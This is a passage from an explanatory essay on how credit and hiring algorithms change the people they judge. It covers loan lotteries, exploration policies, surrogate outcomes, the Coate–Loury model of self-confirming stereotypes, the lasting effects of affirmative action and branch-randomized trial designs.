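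After adjusting for starting scores, members who took the loan later had scores about 11 points higher than those who didn't. A credit union without a trial might attribute the whole difference to the loan. Burke and colleagues attribute it to selection: people whose scores were about to improve were more likely to sign up. This seems plausible, but the wide interval also includes an effect of +11.

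The effect also varied widely among members. The researchers used a causal forest, a machine-learning method that searches for characteristics associated with larger or smaller effects. After six months, the offer had raised scores by 15 points among the third of members with the least existing instalment borrowing and lowered them by 17 points among the third with the most. The second group missed more payments, mostly on other loans. The researchers advise steering heavily indebted members away from the product, but a lender that knew only the average effect would have no reason to treat the two groups differently.

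### Harm and cost

A lottery near the cutoff will approve some people who then default and lose access to credit for years. The main argument for running one anyway is that the lender doesn't know in advance whether approving or rejecting these applicants is the harmful decision. Suppose the lender gets 20,000 applications a year from people with scores between 620 and 650. If the steep function is right, a trial with 2,300 extra loans lowers borrowers' scores by 11,500 points in total, while lowering the cutoff without a trial would lower them by 100,000 points a year. If the gradual function is right, keeping the old cutoff deprives these applicants of 140,000 points a year.

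People rejected by a lottery have less reason to complain if they would have been rejected without it. In South Africa, the lottery only added approvals, so nobody who met the lender's usual standard lost a loan because of it. A trial of a higher cutoff would have to reject people who normally qualify, which is much harder to justify.

Consent is more awkward. The South African applicants did not know that the lender's decision was partly random. Telling them might have changed how they used the loan or whether they repaid it, but some people would object to being in an experiment without their knowledge. In St. Louis, members agreed to join a research study, which two ethics boards approved.

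Chouldechova and Roth's concern about uneven burdens also applies, because a disadvantaged group may make up most of the applicants just below a cutoff. Its members would then bear most of the trial's defaults, though they would also receive most of its loans. The lender can stop the trial if defaults reach a preset rate. It could also forgive defaulters' debts, but the trial would then measure the effect of a more lenient loan than the one the lender plans to offer.

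The financial cost depends on the lender's margins. In South Africa, 71.5% of the marginal borrowers repaid in full, compared with 76.4% of those approved normally. The marginal loans still earned an average of 201 rand ($32) each after staff costs, so the trial paid for itself, but few banks charge 200% interest as that lender did. If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, a trial with 2,300 approvals would cost it the profit from about 1,200 repaid loans if the gradual function is right, or about 1,800 if the steep one is.

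### A small lottery that keeps running

A lender can spread this cost over time with an exploration policy, a rule that keeps giving some applicants a decision they would not otherwise get. Suppose it gets 10,000 applications a year from people with scores between 620 and 650 and approves a random 5% of them. After following one year's applicants, it can estimate the average effect of a loan with a standard error of about 2.8 points. With four years' applicants, the standard error falls to 1.4. Continuing the random approvals also shows whether the effect changes in a recession, which a single trial can't do.

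The lender can also move down the scale in stages. It might start with applicants between 635 and 650, for whom the average effect is +8.5 under the gradual function and +2.5 under the steep one. For applicants between 620 and 635, the averages are +5.5 and −12.5. If the gain in the first stage is small, the lender would have reason to expect harm in the second. This fits the advice in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* to explore gradually and stay close to the existing model.

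Some exploration policies, known as bandit algorithms, shift the lottery toward whichever decision has worked best so far. They are more useful for choosing advertisements, where results arrive in seconds. If the outcome is a credit score two years later, tens of thousands of people will have applied before the algorithm can use the first applicant's result.

### Legal limits and what lenders test

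Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang write that regulation currently prevents lenders from assigning interest rates at random, but this doesn't rule out every lending experiment. The South African lender randomized approvals and offered nearly all winners its standard terms. The researchers' analysis shows that if a prediction affects people only through a later decision, an analyst can learn its effect from randomness in that decision, without random predictions or interest rates.

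The South African trial doesn't settle what American law allows. South Africa had lifted its interest rate ceilings in 1992 and restored some only in 2007. The St. Louis trial was American, but it randomized an enrolment step for a product that carries no credit risk, so it is weak evidence of how regulators would react to an approval lottery.

Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022), in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, explain that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination by race, sex and certain other characteristics in any part of a credit transaction. A lottery that ignores those characteristics treats no one differently because of them. Measuring whether a loan's effect differs between groups is harder, because outside mortgages a regulation under the act generally bars lenders from asking applicants about race or sex. It lets lenders ask voluntary questions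 to test their own compliance, but few do, possibly because they fear creating evidence against themselves.

Many lenders instead guess race from surnames and addresses. If the guesses are right for 80% of people in each of two equal groups, a true 5-point difference between the effects on the two groups is measured as 3 points. The trial then needs about 25,000 applicants per arm rather than 9,000.

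Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 lawyers, engineers, regulators and vendors about how American financial institutions test for discrimination. Lenders typically do the following:

- They check whether a model's inputs include race or sex, or stand in for them.
- They compare outcomes between groups, for example with the ratio of approval rates.
- If they find a large gap, they look for a model that performs about as well with a smaller one.

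Most lenders search for a fairer model by removing one input at a time and retraining, though a few build thousands of candidate models. Neither method measures how a loan affects the borrower.

Interviewees said that regulators' examinations were the main reason for this work, and one lawyer warned that testing without a legal requirement could increase a firm's legal risk. Many described firms that would accept almost no loss of accuracy for a smaller gap, though one pointed out that firms may let a model's performance slip by several percent before retraining it. Such firms seem unlikely to pay for a trial of delayed impact unless a regulator asks for one. Regulatory pressure may be weakening, since the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has removed liability for unintended disparities from its lending regulation, although courts have consistently read the underlying act as covering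 those disparities.

### When the design changes the answer

A trial measures the effect of a rule as particular people applied it at a particular time. In the South African trial, staff lent to about half of the people the program had picked, presumably the half they trusted most. A classifier that approved all of them automatically would reach riskier borrowers, and its loans might do less good.

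Results can also differ between places. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, used a similar lottery for small-business owners in Manila and found no support for the usual argument that credit raises profits, business size and household consumption.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, study how a trial's design can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. One of their examples is a Wisconsin trial in which a single judge saw a computer's risk score for even-numbered cases and not for odd-numbered ones. The standard analysis assumes that seeing the score in one case doesn't affect decisions in others. But a judge who values consistency might ignore a score that is available only half the time.

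In one of Raji and Liu's models, the judge follows the score's recommendations only after seeing scores in more than a certain share of past cases. Suppose that share is 60% and following the recommendations would lead the judge to release 20 more defendants in every 100. A trial that shows the score in half of the cases would then find no effect, even though showing it in every case would eventually lead to those 20 additional releases per 100. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less when the score flags too many people as high-risk, or when they see it make mistakes. These are hypotheses about behaviour, which Raji and Liu explored in simulations based on the Wisconsin data.

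The same problem can arise with loan officers. To address it, the lender can randomize twice, first the share of cases in which each officer sees the score, such as 25%, 50% or 100%, and then which cases those are. If the effect grows with the share, a partial rollout understates the effect of full use. Even showing officers every score can have no effect if they ignore the advice. Liu and colleagues, in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given a tool for recommending employment programmes and largely disregarded it.

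A lottery among individual applicants also can't show how borrowers affect one another or how a new rule would change who applies. Measuring these effects requires trials that randomize whole branches or regions.

### Short-term stand-ins for long-term outcomes

A lender may not want to wait three years for a trial's results. It can use a surrogate, a short-term outcome that predicts the long-term one. Let h(s) be the average score after three years among earlier applicants whose score after six months was s. The estimated long-term effect is then

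average h(s) among approved applicants − average h(s) among rejected applicants

Suppose that in the earlier records, each extra point after six months is associated with 0.6 extra points after three years. If approval adds 10 points after six months in the trial, the estimated effect after three years is a gain of 6 points.

An early score can stand in for a later one only if the loan affects the later score entirely through the early one. This fails if a borrower looks fine after six months but has used up her savings making the payments. The link between early and late scores must also be causal and hold for the new applicants.

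Both kinds of evidence on real loans suggest caution about short-term results. British payday loans seemed to help borrowers at first, but missed payments later rose. In St. Louis, the large differences between credit union members after six months were no longer detectable after 18. A credit union that had stopped measuring at six months might have promised lasting gains to members with few other debts.

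Credit scores are an even poorer surrogate for well-being. Among the South African applicants who had a score about a year after applying, the correlation between the score and an index of survey outcomes such as income, hunger and health was −0.10. The correlation between having a score at all and the index was +0.12. A lender can improve its forecast by combining several early measures, such as missed payments, savings and employment, but it should still follow the trial's applicants for the full three years to check the forecast.

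### Applying a trial to a new classifier

Lenders and courts update their models far more often than they can run trials. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) uses an earlier trial to calculate the best and worst average outcomes that a new, untested model could produce.

Their central assumption is that a correct prediction never leaves a person worse off than an incorrect one would. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 1 and decision-makers trust an old and a new model equally, so a person's outcome is the same under both when the two predictions agree. The models agree on 70% of people, whose outcomes averaged 0.8 in the trial. The new model corrects the old one's errors for another 20%, whose outcomes averaged 0.5, and makes new errors for the remaining 10%, whose outcomes averaged 0.7.

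Without the assumption, the people on whom the models disagree could average anything from 0 to 1 under the new model. The overall average would be between 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and 0.56 + 0.3 = 0.86. With the assumption, the 20% must average at least 0.5 and the 10% at most 0.7. The range narrows to

0.56 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.66 to 0.56 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.83

The full method also accounts for trust by assuming that people follow a more accurate model more closely, so its correct predictions do more good and its mistakes do more harm. It can also assume that a neutral prediction, such as no alert, has the same effect whichever model makes it.

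Zhang and colleagues tested the method on data from a real bail experiment, but simulated the decisions and outcomes. The trial's model alerted the judge to 28.1% of defendants. The outcome, again between 0 and 1, was higher if the defendant appeared in court and slightly lower if bail was required.

| New model | Share of defendants flagged | Bounds | Width | Width with an earlier method | True value |
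| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same risk score, lower threshold for an alert | 80.2% | 0.430 to 0.761 | 0.331 | 0.704 | 0.726 |
| New risk score, same threshold | 45.6% | 0.616 to 0.737 | 0.121 | 0.362 | 0.728 |

The new bounds are less than half as wide, but their width of 0.331 is still a third of the scale. If the court's existing model averaged 0.70, neither row would show whether the new model was better. The bounds are widest for the model that differs most from the one in the trial, which is also the model a court would most want guidance on.

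A trial can show that the assumptions are wrong, for example if people do worse on average when the model is right about them, but it can't confirm that the assumptions hold. The method also works best when analysts eventually learn the correct prediction for everyone and the model's prediction doesn't affect what the correct one is, as with many medical diagnoses. Lending is a poor fit, because lenders observe repayment only for people who get loans, and repayment can depend on the interest rate set using the prediction. A loan also may not leave a borrower better off, even if the model correctly predicts that she will repay it.

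## Evidence on who applies and how applicants prepare

To predict its next applicant pool, a lender also needs to know who would apply under a new rule and what they would do beforehand to qualify, neither of which it can learn from a lottery among current applicants.

Write n(x) for the number of people in the lender's area with score x and a(x) for the share of them who apply. The average score among applicants is

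Σₓ x · n(x) · a(x) / Σₓ n(x) · a(x)

Loans change n(x) by moving borrowers to new scores, and Δ(x) describes only this part of the change. Preparation also changes n(x), even among people who never get a loan. Discouragement changes a(x) but not anyone's score.

### An average that rises while nobody improves

Suppose all 100 people in a town apply for a loan, and the lender rejects everyone with a score of 580. Most of those rejected don't apply again the next year.

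| Score | Applicants in year 1 | Applicants in year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 580 | 40 | 10 |
| 640 | 30 | 30 |
| 700 | 30 | 30 |
| Average score | 634 | 657 |

The average among applicants rises by 23 points, although none of the 100 people's scores has changed. If good loans then raise everyone's score by 10 points, and the other 30 people hear of this and apply again, the average among applicants falls from 657 to 644. A lender that tracked only its applicants would conclude that its loans did harm. Credit bureau records on all 100 people would show the 10-point gain.

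Repayment rates at a given score offer a partial check on how applicants are changing. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes a covariate shift, where only the mix of features changes, from a concept shift, where the same features become associated with different outcomes. Suppose 80% of borrowers with a score of 680 repay. If low scorers stop applying, or if people improve their finances along with their scores, that rate can stay at 80%. If a quarter of the people at 680 got there through credit coaching and only 60% of them repay, the rate falls to 75%. A loan that itself makes repayment harder would also lower the rate, so a fall doesn't prove that coaching is the cause.

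### Who finishes an application

The clearest evidence on withdrawal comes from hiring. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web-developer job in the United States and invited all 726 people who expressed interest to answer five written interview questions. They told a randomly chosen group that AI software would assess the answers and told the rest that a hiring team would, but kept the interview otherwise identical.

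| | Told a hiring team would assess | Told AI would assess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women who completed the application | 52% | 69% |
| Men who completed it | 60% | 48% |
| Women's share of completed applications | 22% | 29% |

Applicants did not become better or worse programmers between reading the email and starting the interview, so the experiment separates withdrawal from preparation. The changes in completion are statistically significant for both sexes, but the change in women's share of the pool is not (p = 0.11).

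Expected bias may explain part of the result. In a separate survey of 129 people working in tech, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from a hiring team than from AI. Avery and colleagues found no significant difference between the two expectations among women who had completed the application, which would fit if the women who most feared human bias had already dropped out.

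A larger experiment suggests that the effect of AI doesn't hold in every setting. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) randomized the next step for 3,296 applicants to three technology jobs. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those asked to do a live online interview and 40% of those asked to record an interview alone. Telling applicants that AI would assess the recording made no significant difference overall. Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, and this gap was similar whoever assessed it.

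The recorded interviews deterred strong candidates almost as much as applicants overall. Among applicants whose CVs scored in the top quarter, 89% continued when there was no interview and 40% continued when there was a recorded one. The employer was left with a pool that was half the size and no better by CV score.

Both experiments began after people had expressed interest. They can't show who saw the advertisement but didn't respond, or whether the use of AI would lead people to learn different skills over several years.

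### A belief that confirms itself

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model how a selection rule affects preparation. Workers decide whether to pay for training before they meet an employer. The employer can't see who has trained, so it uses each worker's group and an imperfect test result to decide whom to put in a better job. Every worker wants this job, but only trained workers can do it well.

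Suppose the better job is worth $10,000 to a worker, and the cost of training varies evenly across workers from nothing to $10,000. The test has three possible results:

| | Clear pass | Unclear | Clear fail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained worker | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Untrained worker | 0% | 30% | 70% |

The employer loses twice as much by promoting an untrained worker as it gains by promoting a trained one, so it promotes a worker only if she is at least two-thirds likely to have trained. Whether it promotes her then depends on what it believes about her group.

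If the employer believes that 70% of the group has trained, it estimates an 82% chance that a worker with an unclear result has trained, and it promotes her. Training therefore raises a worker's chance of promotion from 30% to 100%. That increase is worth $7,000, so the 70% of workers whose training costs less than this will train, which makes the employer's belief correct.

If the employer believes that 40% have trained, the probability that someone with an unclear result has trained is only 57%, so the employer promotes only those with clear passes. Training then raises the chance of promotion from 0% to 40%, which is worth $4,000. At that value 40% train, so this belief is correct too.

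In the general model, a self-confirming belief π is a solution of

π = G(β(s\*(π)))

Here s\*(π) is the test standard the employer sets if it believes that a share π has trained, β(s) is what training is worth to a worker who faces standard s, and G is the share of workers whose training costs are below β(s). If the equation has several solutions, two groups with identical abilities and costs can end up at different solutions. Coate and Loury show that the lower belief is worse for both the employer and the workers.

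Ordinary evidence won't expose the problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the same property in classifiers, where the data that a model generates at a stable point do not refute it. Promoting a random half of the workers with unclear results from the less trusted group wouldn't expose the problem either. The employer would find that 57% of those promoted could do the job, as it believed, because the workers had decided whether to train before the random selection. One employer also can't fix the problem by announcing a lower standard, because workers don't know which employer they will meet.

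### When affirmative action ends the belief

Suppose a government requires the employer to promote both groups at the same rate. The employer believes that 70% of the majority and 40% of the minority have trained. Without the requirement, it promotes 79% of the majority and 16% of the minority.

If the minority is 10% of the workforce, the employer can comply most cheaply by still promoting 79% of the majority and matching that rate in the minority. To do so, it must promote every minority worker with an unclear result and half of those who clearly failed. An untrained minority worker now has a 65% chance of promotion, so training is worth only $3,500 and fewer people train. If the two groups are equally large, promoting so many failed workers would cost too much, so the employer promotes 58% of each group. That includes minority workers with unclear results but not those who fail, so training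 is worth $7,000.

| Round | Minority trained, if it is 10% of workers | Minority trained, if it is 50% of workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the policy | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 35% | 70% |
| 2 | 32% | 65% |
| 3 | 31% | 70% |
| Long run | 30% | 70% |

In the first case, the policy makes the employer's belief more negative, though still accurate. In the second, the policy ends the difference between the groups, and the government could then remove the requirement without affecting promotions.

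Coate and Loury prove that equal promotion rates must lead to equal beliefs if a stricter standard always means fewer promotions after workers adjust their training. The example violates this condition because a 79% promotion rate can result from either a normal standard, under which 70% of workers train, or a very lenient one, under which 30% do. As a rough guide, they suggest that the policy will work when the test reveals little about training, or when training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the best incentives.

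Laboratory tests don't show which outcome is more likely in practice. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot easily reproduced the good outcome, but their participants invested more than the theory predicts. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021) subsidized firms for hiring workers from the group that suffered discrimination. The subsidy almost eliminated discriminatory hiring, but few of the benefits remained after it ended.

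### Workplaces after the duty ends

Real employers behaved differently. Under an executive order of 1965, American firms with at least 50 employees and a federal contract of $50,000 or more had to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (Miller, 2017) compared 36,030 workplaces that came under this requirement and later left it between 1978 and 2004 with workplaces that never had a federal contract.

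Before the first contract, the Black share of employees at these workplaces followed the same trend as elsewhere. Over the next five years it rose from 13.5% by an average of about 0.8 percentage points, and it rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the duty ended. This later increase was no larger at firms that went on to win another contract, which suggests that firms didn't continue just because they hoped for one.

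Coate and Loury's mechanism can't easily explain this increase in Black employment, since one local employer winning a contract gives a worker little reason to train. Miller argues that the duty led firms to invest in better ways of finding and judging candidates, such as job tests and links with schools, and that they kept using them. The laboratory firms may have had no such methods to improve. But the data cover only employees, not applicants, hires or departures, so the increase could also come from more Black people applying, different choices among the same applicants, or fewer Black employees leaving.

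Miller and Segal (2012), in *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, used the timing and outcomes of discrimination lawsuits against American law-enforcement agencies to estimate the effects of court-imposed affirmative action. It raised Black employment by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains likewise did not erode in the fifteen years after it ended.

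### Randomizing branches, regions and dates

Interference can make a change look much more effective in a trial than it would be if applied everywhere. Suppose 100 women each apply to one of ten similar job advertisements, ten to each. An analyst rewords five of the advertisements, and ten women switch to them. The reworded advertisements now get 12 applications each and the others get 8, a 50% advantage. But the total is still 100, and rewording all ten advertisements would not increase it.

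In *Spillovers and Scalability in Job Ad Experiments*, Del Carpio and Fujiwara (2023) randomized gender-neutral wording across all the job postings on a Spanish-language technology platform. The reworded postings attracted more women. Some of these women might otherwise have applied to other postings, so the study also examines spillovers between reworded and unchanged postings.

A lender can deal with interference by randomizing whole towns. Everyone in a chosen town faces the new cutoff, so the comparison between towns includes withdrawal, preparation and the effects of borrowers on each other. To separate these, the lender needs more than the total:

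- Credit records on all residents, including those who never apply, separate changes in people's scores from changes in who applies.
- A second lottery within towns measures interference. The lender could approve 25% of marginal applicants in some towns and 75% in others, then compare the *rejected* applicants. If they average 645 a year later in the first set of towns and 642 in the second, other people's loans cost them 3 points.
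- Announcing the new rule a year early in some towns shows how much people prepare, provided that nothing else changes in that year.

The drawback is that such a trial needs many towns or branches. An individual lottery needed about 2,300 applicants per arm to detect a 5-point effect. If branches have m applicants each, and a share ρ of the variation in scores is between branches, the lender must multiply that number by

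1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.05, branch averages differ by a standard deviation of about 13 points, and the requirements are as follows:

| Applicants per branch | Applicants per arm | Branches per arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7,900 | 159 |
| 200 | 25,200 | 126 |
| 2,000 | 232,200 | 116 |

Adding applicants to each branch hardly reduces the number of branches needed, because people at one branch share the same local economy. Comparing each branch with its own previous year reduces it much more. If the yearly changes in branch averages usually differ from one another by only about 4 points, about a dozen large branches per arm would be enough, though a single factory closure could then distort the result.

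A lender that intends to adopt the rule everywhere can randomize the order in which branches introduce it. Miller's study resembles an unplanned version of this design. The effects it found were still growing after five years, which suggests that a gap of a few months between the first and last branches would miss most of them. The effects also persisted after the affirmative action duty ended, so a branch that has returned to the old rule is a poor comparison. Miller argues that earlier research underestimated the effects of affirmative action because its comparison groups included former contractors.

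Training decisions are the hardest to test this way because they depend on what employers across a whole labour market will do. An experiment would have to randomize entire labour markets, and few countries have a hundred separate ones.

### A small experiment with a behavioural model

An easier alternative is to measure how individuals respond to incentives and use a model to predict what everyone would do under a new rule. Suppose a lender's formula adds w points for each additional credit line, and an applicant who knows the formula opens w/c extra lines, where c measures how hard it is to open one. The lender explains the formula to a random group of applicants when w is 10, and they open half a line more than the others on average, so c is 20. The extra lines raise their scores by w²/c = 5 points without making them any more likely to repay. The model predicts that tripling the weight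 to 30 would raise scores by 45 points, again with no improvement in repayment.

The prediction for w = 30 depends on the assumed form of the response, because the experiment tested only one weight. It also leaves out effects that appear only at scale, such as a market for credit coaches, which a national formula might create but a few hundred informed applicants won't.

Avery and colleagues used a related approach to study why people abandon recorded interviews. In their model, a person completes an interview if

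chance of success × value of the job − cost of the interview ≥ value of other options

In a survey, 606 people who said they would apply for the advertised jobs considered a hypothetical invitation to either a live or a recorded interview. They thought firms invited 35% of applicants to recorded interviews and 21% to live ones, and they considered recorded interviews less fair. When told that the firm had invited 75% of applicants, they rated their likelihood of completing the interview at 6.5 out of 10, compared with 8.5 when told it had invited 3%. An employer could use such answers to predict how inviting fewer applicants would affect completion, but stated intentions seem to be an unreliable guide to the size of an effect. These participants rated their likelihood of completing a live interview at 8.8 and a recorded one at 8.0, while the real completion rates were 68% and 40%.

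### What existing applicants reveal about potential ones

Even a good estimate for current applicants may not hold for people who have never applied. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model trained on a sample will predict outcomes in the wider population when both groups react to its predictions. In their worst case, the sample fulfils the predictions and the population negates them.

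Suppose a lender's model predicts that 80% of a certain type of applicant will repay. Existing customers of this type get cheaper loans because of the prediction, and 85% of them repay. The lender takes this as a sign that its model is, if anything, too cautious, and advertises to everyone of the same type. Some newcomers have learned to look like good customers, and only 70% of the newcomers repay. Retraining on existing customers would have raised the predicted repayment rate toward 85%, making it even less accurate for the newcomers.

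Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on the resulting prediction errors, assuming only that people's reactions change continuously with the model, whatever the motive or mechanism. One input is the share of people in the sample who visibly changed their behaviour, used to estimate the share in the population. They illustrate the limits with German employment records and a hypothetical job centre that tests a model in Bavaria before the whole country adopts it. The guarantee weakens as the centre assigns more people to training based on the model's predictions, so an institution faces a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it.

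The theory assumes that the original sample was drawn at random from the population. A pilot in randomly chosen job centres could come close to this, but a bank's customers chose to apply and the bank chose to accept them. The limits also apply to prediction errors, not to the effects of loans on borrowers.

### Repeated withdrawal in a simulation

In the hiring experiments, people decided only once whether to continue. Researchers still rely mostly on simulation to study what happens when rejected people and their friends give up over many rounds. Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate a lender and its applicants in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*. Each applicant observes the results of ten neighbours, eight of them from her own group. A rejected applicant stops applying if she would have defaulted, if she would have repaid but the lender has now rejected her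 twice in a row, or if the lender is rejecting a larger share of her own group than of the other group among her neighbours.

| Lender's rule | Still applying in round 5 | Gap between groups in round 2, points | Gap in round 5, points | Long-term unfairness in round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fairness rule | 15.0% | 26.6 | 14.0 | 0.244 |
| Equal opportunity | 22.4% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.329 |
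| Demographic parity | 18.0% | 9.4 | 2.8 | 0.610 |
| Long-term counterfactual fairness | 24.2% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.053 |

The last rule requires that an applicant's later chance of approval not depend on her group. The unfairness measure shows how far the two groups' prospects diverge over time, and zero is best.

Without a fairness rule, the lender looked fairer when applicants could leave than when everyone had to stay, because the disadvantaged applicants were the ones who left. The shrinking gap in the first row is misleading for a similar reason. If the two groups are the same size, the figures imply that about 57% of the disadvantaged group and 84% of the other group were still applying in round 2, and about 8% and 22% in round 5. The gap narrowed because few applicants remained in either group, but the disadvantaged group's position relative to the other group got worse.

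The data are synthetic, and Dankloff and colleagues call their results preliminary. They chose the number of neighbours and the two-rejection limit, and assumed that people respond to bad news from friends but not to good news. A lender could replace some of these assumptions with evidence from credit bureau records, which could show how many rejected applicants apply again to any lender. The records would also help separate people who have given up on credit from those who have gone to a competitor, two groups that the simulation treats alike.
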